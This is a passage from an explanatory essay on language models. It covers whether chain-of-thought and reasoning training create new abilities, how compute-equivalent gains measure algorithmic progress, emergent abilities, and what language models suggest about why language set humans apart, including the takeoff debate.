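Thinking in words can also harm people's performance. For example, people who describe a face are sometimes worse at recognising it afterwards. In 2024 Liu, Griffiths and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models and found tasks on which a chain of thought lowered the models' scores. If a skill depends on details or patterns that are hard to name, a verbal summary may leave out what matters and still influence the answer. Griffiths presents the finding as a limit of language in the symposium by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*. Lupyan and two other speakers argue there that language helps both people and models. These positions are compatible, since language could help with most problems and still hinder some.

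Other failures seem to come from thinking for too long. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. One simple explanation is that mistakes accumulate. If each step is correct with probability $p$ and the model never corrects itself, the chance that all $n$ steps are correct is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, that chance is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, which makes sense if a stronger model can do more in each step.

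More reasoning also gives a model more chances to replace a good first answer with a worse one. *BrainBench* (2026) found that, on common-sense questions, extra thinking helped with what someone meant socially but hurt on some questions about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more mistakes on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the mistakes, so the length itself seems to cause some of them.

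Overthinking is weaker evidence about language than Liu and colleagues' result, because a model that reasoned in hidden states could also accumulate errors or abandon a correct answer. To show that words are the problem, researchers would have to compare written and wordless reasoning of similar length on the same tasks.

### A new ability or better use of an old one?

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME looks like a new ability, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reasoning training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already write. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

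$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Models with reasoning training did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the version with reasoning training when both had 128 attempts at each. The same thing happened with programming and with mathematics problems that included pictures. Reasoning training seemed to make some rare solutions common and others even rarer.

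A base model might get mathematics answers right by luck given enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that the base model solved on GSM8K, 24 had at least one valid solution. Luck is even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. They also found that the base model was quite likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced.

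Yue and colleagues have good evidence for the models they tested, but these were fairly small, and most of the mathematics models had trained on a limited set of problems. They leave open whether much more training would give a different result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in reply that reasoning training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training follows a suitable curriculum.

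The distinction between creating an ability and drawing it out also becomes less clear for long solutions. Suppose a proof needs 200 consecutive steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is $0.5^{200}$, or about 1 in $10^{60}$, so no realistic number of attempts would produce one. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the chance of a complete proof becomes about 13%. The training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now prove something it could not realistically have proved before. Yue and colleagues' method would count this as a new ability, because the base model would fail in any realistic number of attempts. Most of their problems were short enough for a base model to solve with repeated attempts, while the proofs of 2026 are far longer.

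Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, increased the number of problems the model could solve, even when it was allowed many attempts at each. We would expect this if models pick up new methods mainly from text. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself gone through reasoning training, so the methods can't have come only from text.

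Whether or not reasoning training creates new abilities, it depends on what the model learned before. In R1-Zero's training, if all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A network with random weights would write gibberish every time and never earn a reward, so it would learn nothing. DeepSeek's base model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems, so the training had some existing ability to build on. Similarly, the worked examples of 2022 helped only models that were already good enough at predicting text.

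Chain of thought is therefore closer to an unlock than instruction following is, but only for a system that has already learned a great deal. It is a simple change that affects many kinds of problem, and much of the gain disappears when a model has to answer immediately. Language supplies the knowledge and methods that make the steps worth writing, and a medium the model has already learned to use. The medium looks the easiest of these to replace. Nobody has yet trained a general reasoner by reward alone, without first training it on text.

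## How much of the progress came from a few large steps?

Language models became much better at hard problems through writing out their reasoning, better network designs, better data and far more computing power. To find out whether a few inventions account for most of the progress, researchers have to put these changes on one scale. They usually convert them into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

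### Measuring an invention in compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement without the method. Suppose a model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP scores 40% on a test, and a new method raises its score to 50%. If a model without the method would need $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to score 50%, the method's gain is 5.

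*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to compare methods that developers apply after pretraining. Its figures are based on other researchers' published results, so most of them are minimums.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Put a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
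| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| Teach the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Generate 100 answers and let a second model choose | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |
| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | Unchanged |

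Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute that pretraining had used, so these were cheap improvements.

The figure for InstructGPT is misleading, since InstructGPT was not as capable overall as a GPT-3 trained with 3,900 times the compute would have been. The figure is so high because more pretraining does little to make a model follow instructions. For similar reasons, Davidson and colleagues got an estimate of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on hard mathematics problems, which they found implausible. The measure works best when a method improves the same thing that more compute improves, such as the prediction of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists important changes that the measure leaves out because they are hard to express as efficiency, including the ability to handle images and to use tools.

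### Where the gains in pretraining came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made language model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods were responsible.

The researchers began with ablations, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain was a factor of 1.87, from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A newer way of recording word order gave a factor of 1.44, and the schedule for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements gives 3.55, but undoing all four together increased the compute needed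 by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may work worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

These small improvements could not explain a factor of 22,000. The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted the results with

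$$L(C) = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss in predicting text, $C$ is the compute and $A$ is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent $\alpha$, which determines how fast the loss falls, was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer built as in 2017 and 0.093 for a modern one.

The small difference between 0.067 and 0.089 has a large effect. To match a 2017-style transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.089/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.33}$. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as $C^{0.33}$, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. In the smaller experiments, the modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the advantage at about 77 times for the budgets of 2017. They also extrapolated the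 curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance between data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add up, which is why the shares are in logarithms. The first two changes account for 88%.

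The second change corrected a mistake in 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who told developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Under their formula, a developer with 1,000 times the compute would make the model about 155 times larger but use only about 6 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, which here means by a factor of roughly 32 each. The mistake did little harm to small models but wasted much more compute in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 from the two formulas instead of measuring it, and they admit that nobody knows how many developers had followed the earlier advice.

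"Everything else" combines the factor of about 1.3 from the ablations with a factor of 2 from other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. Anyone who measured progress against LSTMs would find a further tenfold gain by 2025, although nobody had invented anything new.

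Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own figures. They considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design but use more compute each year. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. For someone limited to $10^{16}$ FLOP throughout, all these improvements together might amount to a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

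This also makes a large step hard to recognise when it happens. A researcher with a small computer would have seen the transformer as a useful improvement, but not as an improvement by a factor of hundreds.

### How far to trust the breakdown

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the experiments behind it. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size. A later Epoch AI newsletter objects that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured. With the curve held fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The first two changes still account for most of the total in either case, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated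 is more certain than the total itself.

Better tuning of LSTMs could weaken that conclusion, though. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. Mixture-of-experts models could also be a third large step. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 for their gain, instead of 2, and evidence that this gain also grows with compute.

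The biggest omission in Gundlach and colleagues' tests is data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 on a set of fairly easy tests, and six years of better model design were worth 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 one drew on much more of the Web and used a trained program to pick out useful pages. Together, the two improvements gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period.

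These results are compatible with the transformer having been decisive, because Patel and Han's comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The results do suggest that, after the switch to transformers, finding better text improved small models more than changing the network did. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. They also point out that much work on model design aimed to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that measuring efficiency at a small scale doesn't capture.

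The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess for all improvements in training, including those after pretraining, is a much higher factor of 10 a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. The gap between 1.57 and 10 is partly due to scale and to what each figure includes, but it also shows how poorly anyone can measure the overall rate.

### What reasoning training was worth

Reasoning training came too late to be included in the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI (2025) estimated the gain from this training by plotting the scores of ordinary GPT models against their training compute and reading off how much compute such a model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, an ordinary model would need about 9 times as much compute as GPT-4o used. Comparisons between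 two of Anthropic's Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100.

Part of the gain comes from what the model learned and part from the longer reasoning it writes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could measure the two parts separately, and they contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly means each part contributes a factor of about 3.2. The gain from longer reasoning requires more computation for every answer, because extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

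About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models scored far above the earlier trend on practice papers for a mathematics competition, but were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI suspects that developers find it easier to train models on answers that a program can check, though some tests don't fit this explanation. Most benchmarks have such answers, so benchmark scores may overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

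The estimate also depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. The transformer's figure of 352 is for predicting text at one scale, while reasoning training's figure of 10 is for test scores and includes extra computing when the model answers. So even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the transformer mattered 35 times as much. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably also helps more in larger models, which succeed often enough to earn rewards, but says nobody has measured this properly.

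### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

Emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models, look like another kind of large step. Wei and colleagues collected many examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models from several families did no better than chance when trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP and much better when trained with 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$. The largest GPT-3 couldn't reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same general design, later succeeded at the task.

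Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. When only a perfect answer counts, errors compound, so a model that gets each of $L$ steps right with probability $p$ scores about $p^L$.

On a ten-step task, a model that gets 60% of steps right completes the whole task 0.6% of the time. At 80% it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. The average number of correct steps rises gradually, from 6 to 8 to 9.5, but someone who looks only at completed tasks sees a large jump at the end.

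To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, giving credit for partly correct ones, and the sudden jump became a smooth rise. When they used more test problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which were all-or-nothing.

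Wei and colleagues had already judged this explanation incomplete, since some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, which need no long answer. Later evidence partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU still turns sharply upwards at a certain pretraining loss when it is measured by the probability of the right answer. Berti and colleagues criticise a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, because it would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models as a jump.

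Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that combines parts of both views. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which affects the starting weights, among other things. At many sizes, some models learned to add the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between, even when the score gave credit for near misses. As the models got bigger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually.

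Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. About a third of the time, a company that trains one of each will see only the large model succeed, and may conclude that the skill requires a large model. Its results do jump, but the chance of learning the skill rose steadily with size. A skill can still have a true minimum size, and in the addition experiments no model with a single layer succeeded.

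Individual skills can also appear suddenly during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The probability that a model gave to the right continuation of a repeated sequence stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it gave the earlier version most of the ability. As with induction heads, the model had learned which parts of the text to attend to. All-or-nothing scoring can't produce this result, though it remains a good explanation for many of the jumps on long arithmetic problems.

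### Lumpy inventions, smoother capability

Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2, while the transformer probably improved it by a factor of hundreds at the scale of 2023 models. But the transformer was not wholly new, because researchers had already added attention to older networks.

Capability usually rises much more smoothly over time. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, which developers increase from year to year, so the benefit of that one invention is spread over many years. Broad tests also average over many skills. If a model learns a hundred skills, each in an instant but at different times, its average score rises one point at a time. We therefore can't infer many small inventions from a smooth curve, or a large invention from a jump on one test. Reasoning training is the main exception in recent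 years, because it improved models' mathematics enough to break the earlier trend within months.

The transformer only partly meets the standards for an unlock. It was an identifiable change with very wide effects, but its advantage had no sharp onset. If the extrapolation is right, its abilities would also be possible in principle without it, because a compute-equivalent gain of 352 means that an LSTM with 352 times the compute could predict text as well as a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues note that if an older method stops improving before it reaches the new level, no amount of compute is enough, so the gain has no finite value. That would be an unlock in the strictest sense, but the LSTMs they tested show no sign of such a limit, since they were still improving at the largest sizes.

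## Do language models support the view that language set humans apart?

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. Yet people have split the atom and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. People debating how fast AI will advance often cite this comparison, because if a modest change in our ancestors' brains had such large effects, a modest change to an AI system might too. The inference depends on what the change was, and language models offer a new way to test the possible explanations.

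### Three readings of the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks our ancestors' brains acquired a better general method of thinking. Natural selection alters only a few genes at a time, and it favoured brains that were good at tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals. People with the same kind of brain later designed nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change in a mind's design can make it capable in many subjects at once. In *New report*, an outline of his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he attributes most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and the much earlier *Australopithecus* to better mental software, not to brain size.

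Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks human abilities jumped suddenly because natural selection had not been favouring the relevant skills. Richard Ngo examines his argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Natural selection doesn't favour a skill because it will help an animal's distant descendants, and an individual who passes on knowledge may gain little from it even if the group gains a lot. Once selection did favour these skills, they improved quickly. Developers, by contrast, always select AI systems for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily. One reply to Ngo compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late, for a research problem, and learns it fast because of the mathematics she already knows. Her algebra improves suddenly, although her physics had been improving steadily.

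Ngo is less sure that selection explains the jump. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason other animals lack advanced culture is that selection on individuals didn't favour it, and 15% that cultural skills are simply too complex to evolve easily. He gives 40% to the possibility that culture suddenly becomes much more useful once a species is good enough at other things. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the expected length of the chain, counting the copy that fails, is

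$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At 90% copying accuracy, a skill lasts about 10 copies; at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore make a skill last long enough for somebody to improve it. But catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills might become copyable at different times, and culture as a whole might still grow gradually.

The third reading is the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people are not much better than other apes at thinking in general but are far better at learning from each other. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the version held by the biological anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes human brilliance to sharing information across communities and generations. In his account, a growing stock of know-how favoured bigger brains and better social learners,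 who then added to the stock. Most species never begin this process, because the burden of a big brain outweighs its benefits when there is little to learn from others. Language is the most obvious channel for this learning, and *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the origin of language as arguably a major evolutionary transition.

The cultural account is compatible with the other two. A small genetic change might have made people better at learning from each other, and selection might have favoured such changes only recently.

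### Toddlers, apes and ravens

In the best-known experiment behind the cultural account, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. *Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (2007) quotes their result that the children and the chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children did better than both kinds of ape in dealing with the social world. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both.

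However, Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) notes that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on the physical tests was therefore expected, and the size of the children's lead on the social tests is more informative. The chimpanzees were also about ten years old on average, so the experiment compared toddlers with much more mature animals. It can't separate the effects of culture and brain growth on a child's later progress. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens match apes on such tests with far smaller brains, so the scores may not reflect much of what brain size provides.

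The researchers also disagree about whether apes copy each other the way people do. According to *The method of exclusion (still) cannot identify specific mechanisms of cultural inheritance*, people routinely copy things they could not have invented alone, while well-controlled experiments have not found untrained apes doing this. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts a long-standing complaint that scientists demand proof of imitation or teaching from apes but take it for granted in people. Applying the same standard to both would leave little doubt that people have far more culture, but the difference might look more like one of degree.

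Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They argue that people can process more information and share it better among memory, attention and learning, and that this general difference confounds the evidence for special human abilities. An increase in capacity can look like a new ability because some tasks require a minimum capacity. To notice that a sequence goes ABAB, an animal has to hold at least four items in memory, so one that can hold only three will miss the pattern. Piantadosi also co-wrote the paper that treats language mainly as a tool for communication. The two positions fit together well, because if language doesn't produce human thought, something else has to, and greater capacity is a simple candidate.

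### What language models add to each reading

Language models are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's reading. In 2021 he judged GPT-3 less deeply general than a chimpanzee and thought deeper generality might need a different kind of system. Models of the same broad design have since solved famous open problems, after much more training on text and then on reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues point out that transformers can also classify images and have helped simulate how chicks develop, so the design isn't specific to language. What the network learns from seems to matter a great deal, as Rothschild's comparison with systems trained on video and games also suggests.

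But a child learns to reason from a tiny fraction of the amount of text used to train a model. People may therefore have a much better learning algorithm than a transformer, and a small genetic change may have produced it. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was also the sort of change Yudkowsky has in mind, so the models don't refute his general claim that a change in design can have very large effects. They weaken only the narrower claim that a system needs such a change before it can reason about many subjects.

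Christiano's reading fits the history of AI fairly well. Broad test scores have mostly risen smoothly while developers worked to raise them. Performance in mathematics jumped after reasoning training, which is roughly what he says happens when selection starts to favour a skill it had neglected. But we would need evidence about our ancestors to find out which skills selection had neglected in them.

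Larger models trained on text gain many abilities at once without a new design, as Cantlon and Piantadosi's hypothesis would suggest. Large networks trained on video or games have stayed much narrower. So capacity seems to matter, but it doesn't produce general reasoning regardless of what a network is trained on.

Language models' main contribution to the cultural account is what Rothschild calls a possibility proof that a general-purpose learner with a mature language and a huge collection of texts can acquire a wide range of abilities. Before these models existed, someone could reasonably have doubted that so much of human thinking was available in text. By contrast, the small models trained on TinyStories became fluent but could reason about little beyond the stories, as we would expect if language needs a large stock of culture behind it to have its full effect. But their narrowness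 may be partly due to their small size.

### Starting without a language

A language model learns a language that already exists, whereas the first speakers had to create one. Training a model therefore can't show how language arises, or whether it creates new kinds of thinking, in a population that starts with neither. Newly invented sign languages are more relevant, and *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) reviews what researchers have learned from them.

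Deaf children who have no access to speech or to a sign language often invent their own gestures, called homesign. Homesigners in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua have made gestures for objects, actions and attributes and put them in a consistent order, with the object first, as in "grape-eat". In the 1980s, homesigners in Nicaragua came together for the first time and began to form a new language. A stable vocabulary appeared only after they started to communicate with each other. Some of the grammar came later, when new children learned the language from the first group. To describe a ball bouncing down a hill, early signers typically showed the bouncing and the downward path in a single gesture. Later signers split them into two signs, which they could reuse to describe other movements.

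These children already divided the world into things and actions before anyone had taught them a language. So at least some of the structure of language comes from how people think, which counts against the idea that language creates all of human thought. Other parts of that structure appeared only through communication and teaching, and no child invents a full language alone. The children also had modern human brains, so even their case doesn't show how the first speakers thought.

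Experiments with animals show that passing something on repeatedly can produce structure that no individual set out to create. Arnon and colleagues describe baboons that earned rewards for reproducing random visual patterns, with each animal's attempts becoming the next animal's task. Over many rounds, the patterns became systematically structured, although baboons have no such system of their own. Zebra finches that grow up alone sing a harsh, abnormal song, but when other birds learn from them in turn, a normal song returns within a few generations. Neither experiment showed that this process made the animals better at reasoning.

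Researchers could try a similar experiment with AI. They could give a population of networks a shared task and no human text, let them develop a communication code over many generations, and test whether their reasoning on other tasks improved as the code did. The result would be much better evidence on whether language causes thought than results from another model trained on the Web.

*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that LLMs are useless for linguistics. It describes language as a system inside the mind that builds nested structures of thought, with strings of words as only its outward product. The commentary contrasts trillion-parameter models with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. This is a good reason not to treat an LLM as a model of a child. But linguists had argued that any learner would need machinery specially designed for language, and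 transformers learned grammar without it. That result removes one argument that children must have such machinery, though they may still have it. It therefore also removes some of the support for the idea that acquiring this machinery set humans apart.

### Do models only borrow other people's thinking?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe AI models as efficient engines of imitation. They compared models with children on designing new tools and discovering unfamiliar causal relationships, and concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to do what a child can. If a model reasons well only because the people who wrote its training text did, its success doesn't show that language produces thinking, since people had already done the thinking and written it down.

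Lupyan and colleagues reply that the models' intelligence depends on the mental work of countless people, but "So too does our own intelligence." We borrow number words from other people, for example. If borrowing disqualified a model, it would also disqualify most of what an educated adult can do.

The reply works for modern people but much less well for our distant ancestors, because the first people to count had nobody to learn it from. A language model resembles a child born into a society with schools and libraries. Its success is evidence about how much such a child can gain from them, but it gives no comparable evidence about how people first developed the knowledge that schools and libraries pass on.

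The best language models now also work out the rules of unfamiliar games and prove new theorems, so the idea that they can only imitate is out of date. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner set a more demanding test based on Tomasello's idea of a cultural ratchet, in which each generation starts where the last one stopped. To take part, a model would have to find something new and explain how it improves on what came before, so that others can build on it. At the time, they thought people were doing most of the explaining. A model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 came closer to passing this test. Mathematicians could follow its argument, and one of them soon supplied a definite value for the improvement in the exponent.

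These discoveries don't fully answer the objection about language, though. The models were trained not only on text but also with rewards for correct reasoning, so we can't credit their originality to language alone.

### Has AI already had its cultural jump?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the cultural account to argue that AI won't repeat the human jump. "Sharp left turn" is a name for a sudden, very broad gain in an AI system's abilities. In most species, Pope argues, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. To estimate how much this mattered, he assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

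$$2 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates.}$$

Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, that is equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The calculation relies on a guess that an update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, so it shows only that the potential gain was very large.

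According to Pope, AI development has no waste on this scale. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than splitting it across millions of tiny ones. Each new model also uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old model's training would not help nearly as much as culture helped people. He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly for other reasons.

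A related argument concerns the training data. Our ancestors had neither the skills to learn much from each other nor a large body of knowledge to learn, and each lack helped to preserve the other. Once they had a little of both, the two could grow together. Language models were never in this position, because the Web already existed when they were first trained. A better model makes better use of much the same body of knowledge, but it doesn't repeat the one-time change of gaining access to it.

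The argument is right that this step has already been taken, but having the record does not guarantee being able to use it. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 on the planning problems, probably because of reasoning training, which suggests that using the existing record better can bring large gains. Models also gain little knowledge through use. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer has that information. Later systems can keep notes, but their weights are fixed, so they still closely resemble the animals Pope describes, whose learning dies with them.

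### Kulveit's objections

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit also argues that Pope is too confident about human history. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, mothers affect them before birth, and beavers leave dams. About 10% of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which suggests to Kulveit that monkeys could learn a great deal by watching. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and other animals already had the means, it is odd that only humans took full advantage. Pope answers that the other channels give each generation a fixed benefit, whereas human culture keeps growing. This describes the difference well but doesn't explain its cause.

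Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution. A habit or idea that passes, on average, to more than one new person will spread like an epidemic, and variants that spread better will replace the others. People could acquire useful things such as fire, symbols and trade much faster this way than through genetic change. On this account, people became so good at learning from each other because culture made that skill worth having. We therefore can't assume that whatever is unusual about people today started the process. Chihuahuas are more loyal and less dangerous than wolves, but nobody thinks those traits are why their ancestors became dogs.

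He also imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits, about as much data as 16 typed characters, casts a spell that makes our ancestors much fitter. For a million years, they might have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge and lacked only the string. A large amount of new data and a short piece of new code would then look much the same from a distance, but only the new code would make sudden jumps likely elsewhere.

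We can't use language models to determine which of these stories is true, because they receive the symbols and the accumulated knowledge together. They make Pope's story more plausible in one respect, since more and better text has been a major source of their progress. Kulveit's main point is that we don't know enough about the human jump to use it as a forecast for AI or as a reassurance, and that still holds.

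### One step or several?

All these accounts look for a main cause, but Arnon and colleagues doubt that there was one. They see language as a combination of capacities with separate histories and reject "silver bullet" explanations such as a single mutation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* quotes Piantadosi using the same phrase for theories that attribute intelligence to one cognitive change.

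One of these capacities is learning to make new sounds by listening, which other primates do poorly but some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants do well. Parts of this capacity can be old. Mice, birds and fish all have versions of the gene *FOXP2*, which for a time looked like a good candidate for the source of speech because a change to one letter of it caused serious speech problems in half of a large family. The two changes that distinguish the human protein from that of other apes arose before our ancestors split from the Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. Another capacity is the drive to share information for its own sake, which researchers rarely see in other animals.

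Arnon and colleagues find it more plausible that language developed over hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, than that it appeared within the past 50,000 to 150,000. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. This timing is hard to explain if language was an unlock, meaning a single change with a sharp onset. It is easier to explain if language made it possible for culture to accumulate, but the accumulation was slow and depended on how many people there were to learn from.

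The evidence from Arnon and colleagues counts more against a single cause than against a sudden jump, because several slow changes can still have a sudden effect. If accumulating culture requires good memory, accurate copying and a desire to share, a species with only two of them may show little sign of progress until the third improves. Cultural transmission can also magnify small differences. In simulations that Arnon and colleagues describe, a weak preference in individual learners can, after enough generations, shape a language as strongly as a rigid rule.

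Language models have none of the social drives or vocal skills that people needed to create language, yet they still gain a great deal from it. This shows that using a language requires fewer capacities than inventing one. It also means that we can't use the models to determine which of those drives or skills people developed last.

### How far should the models change our minds?

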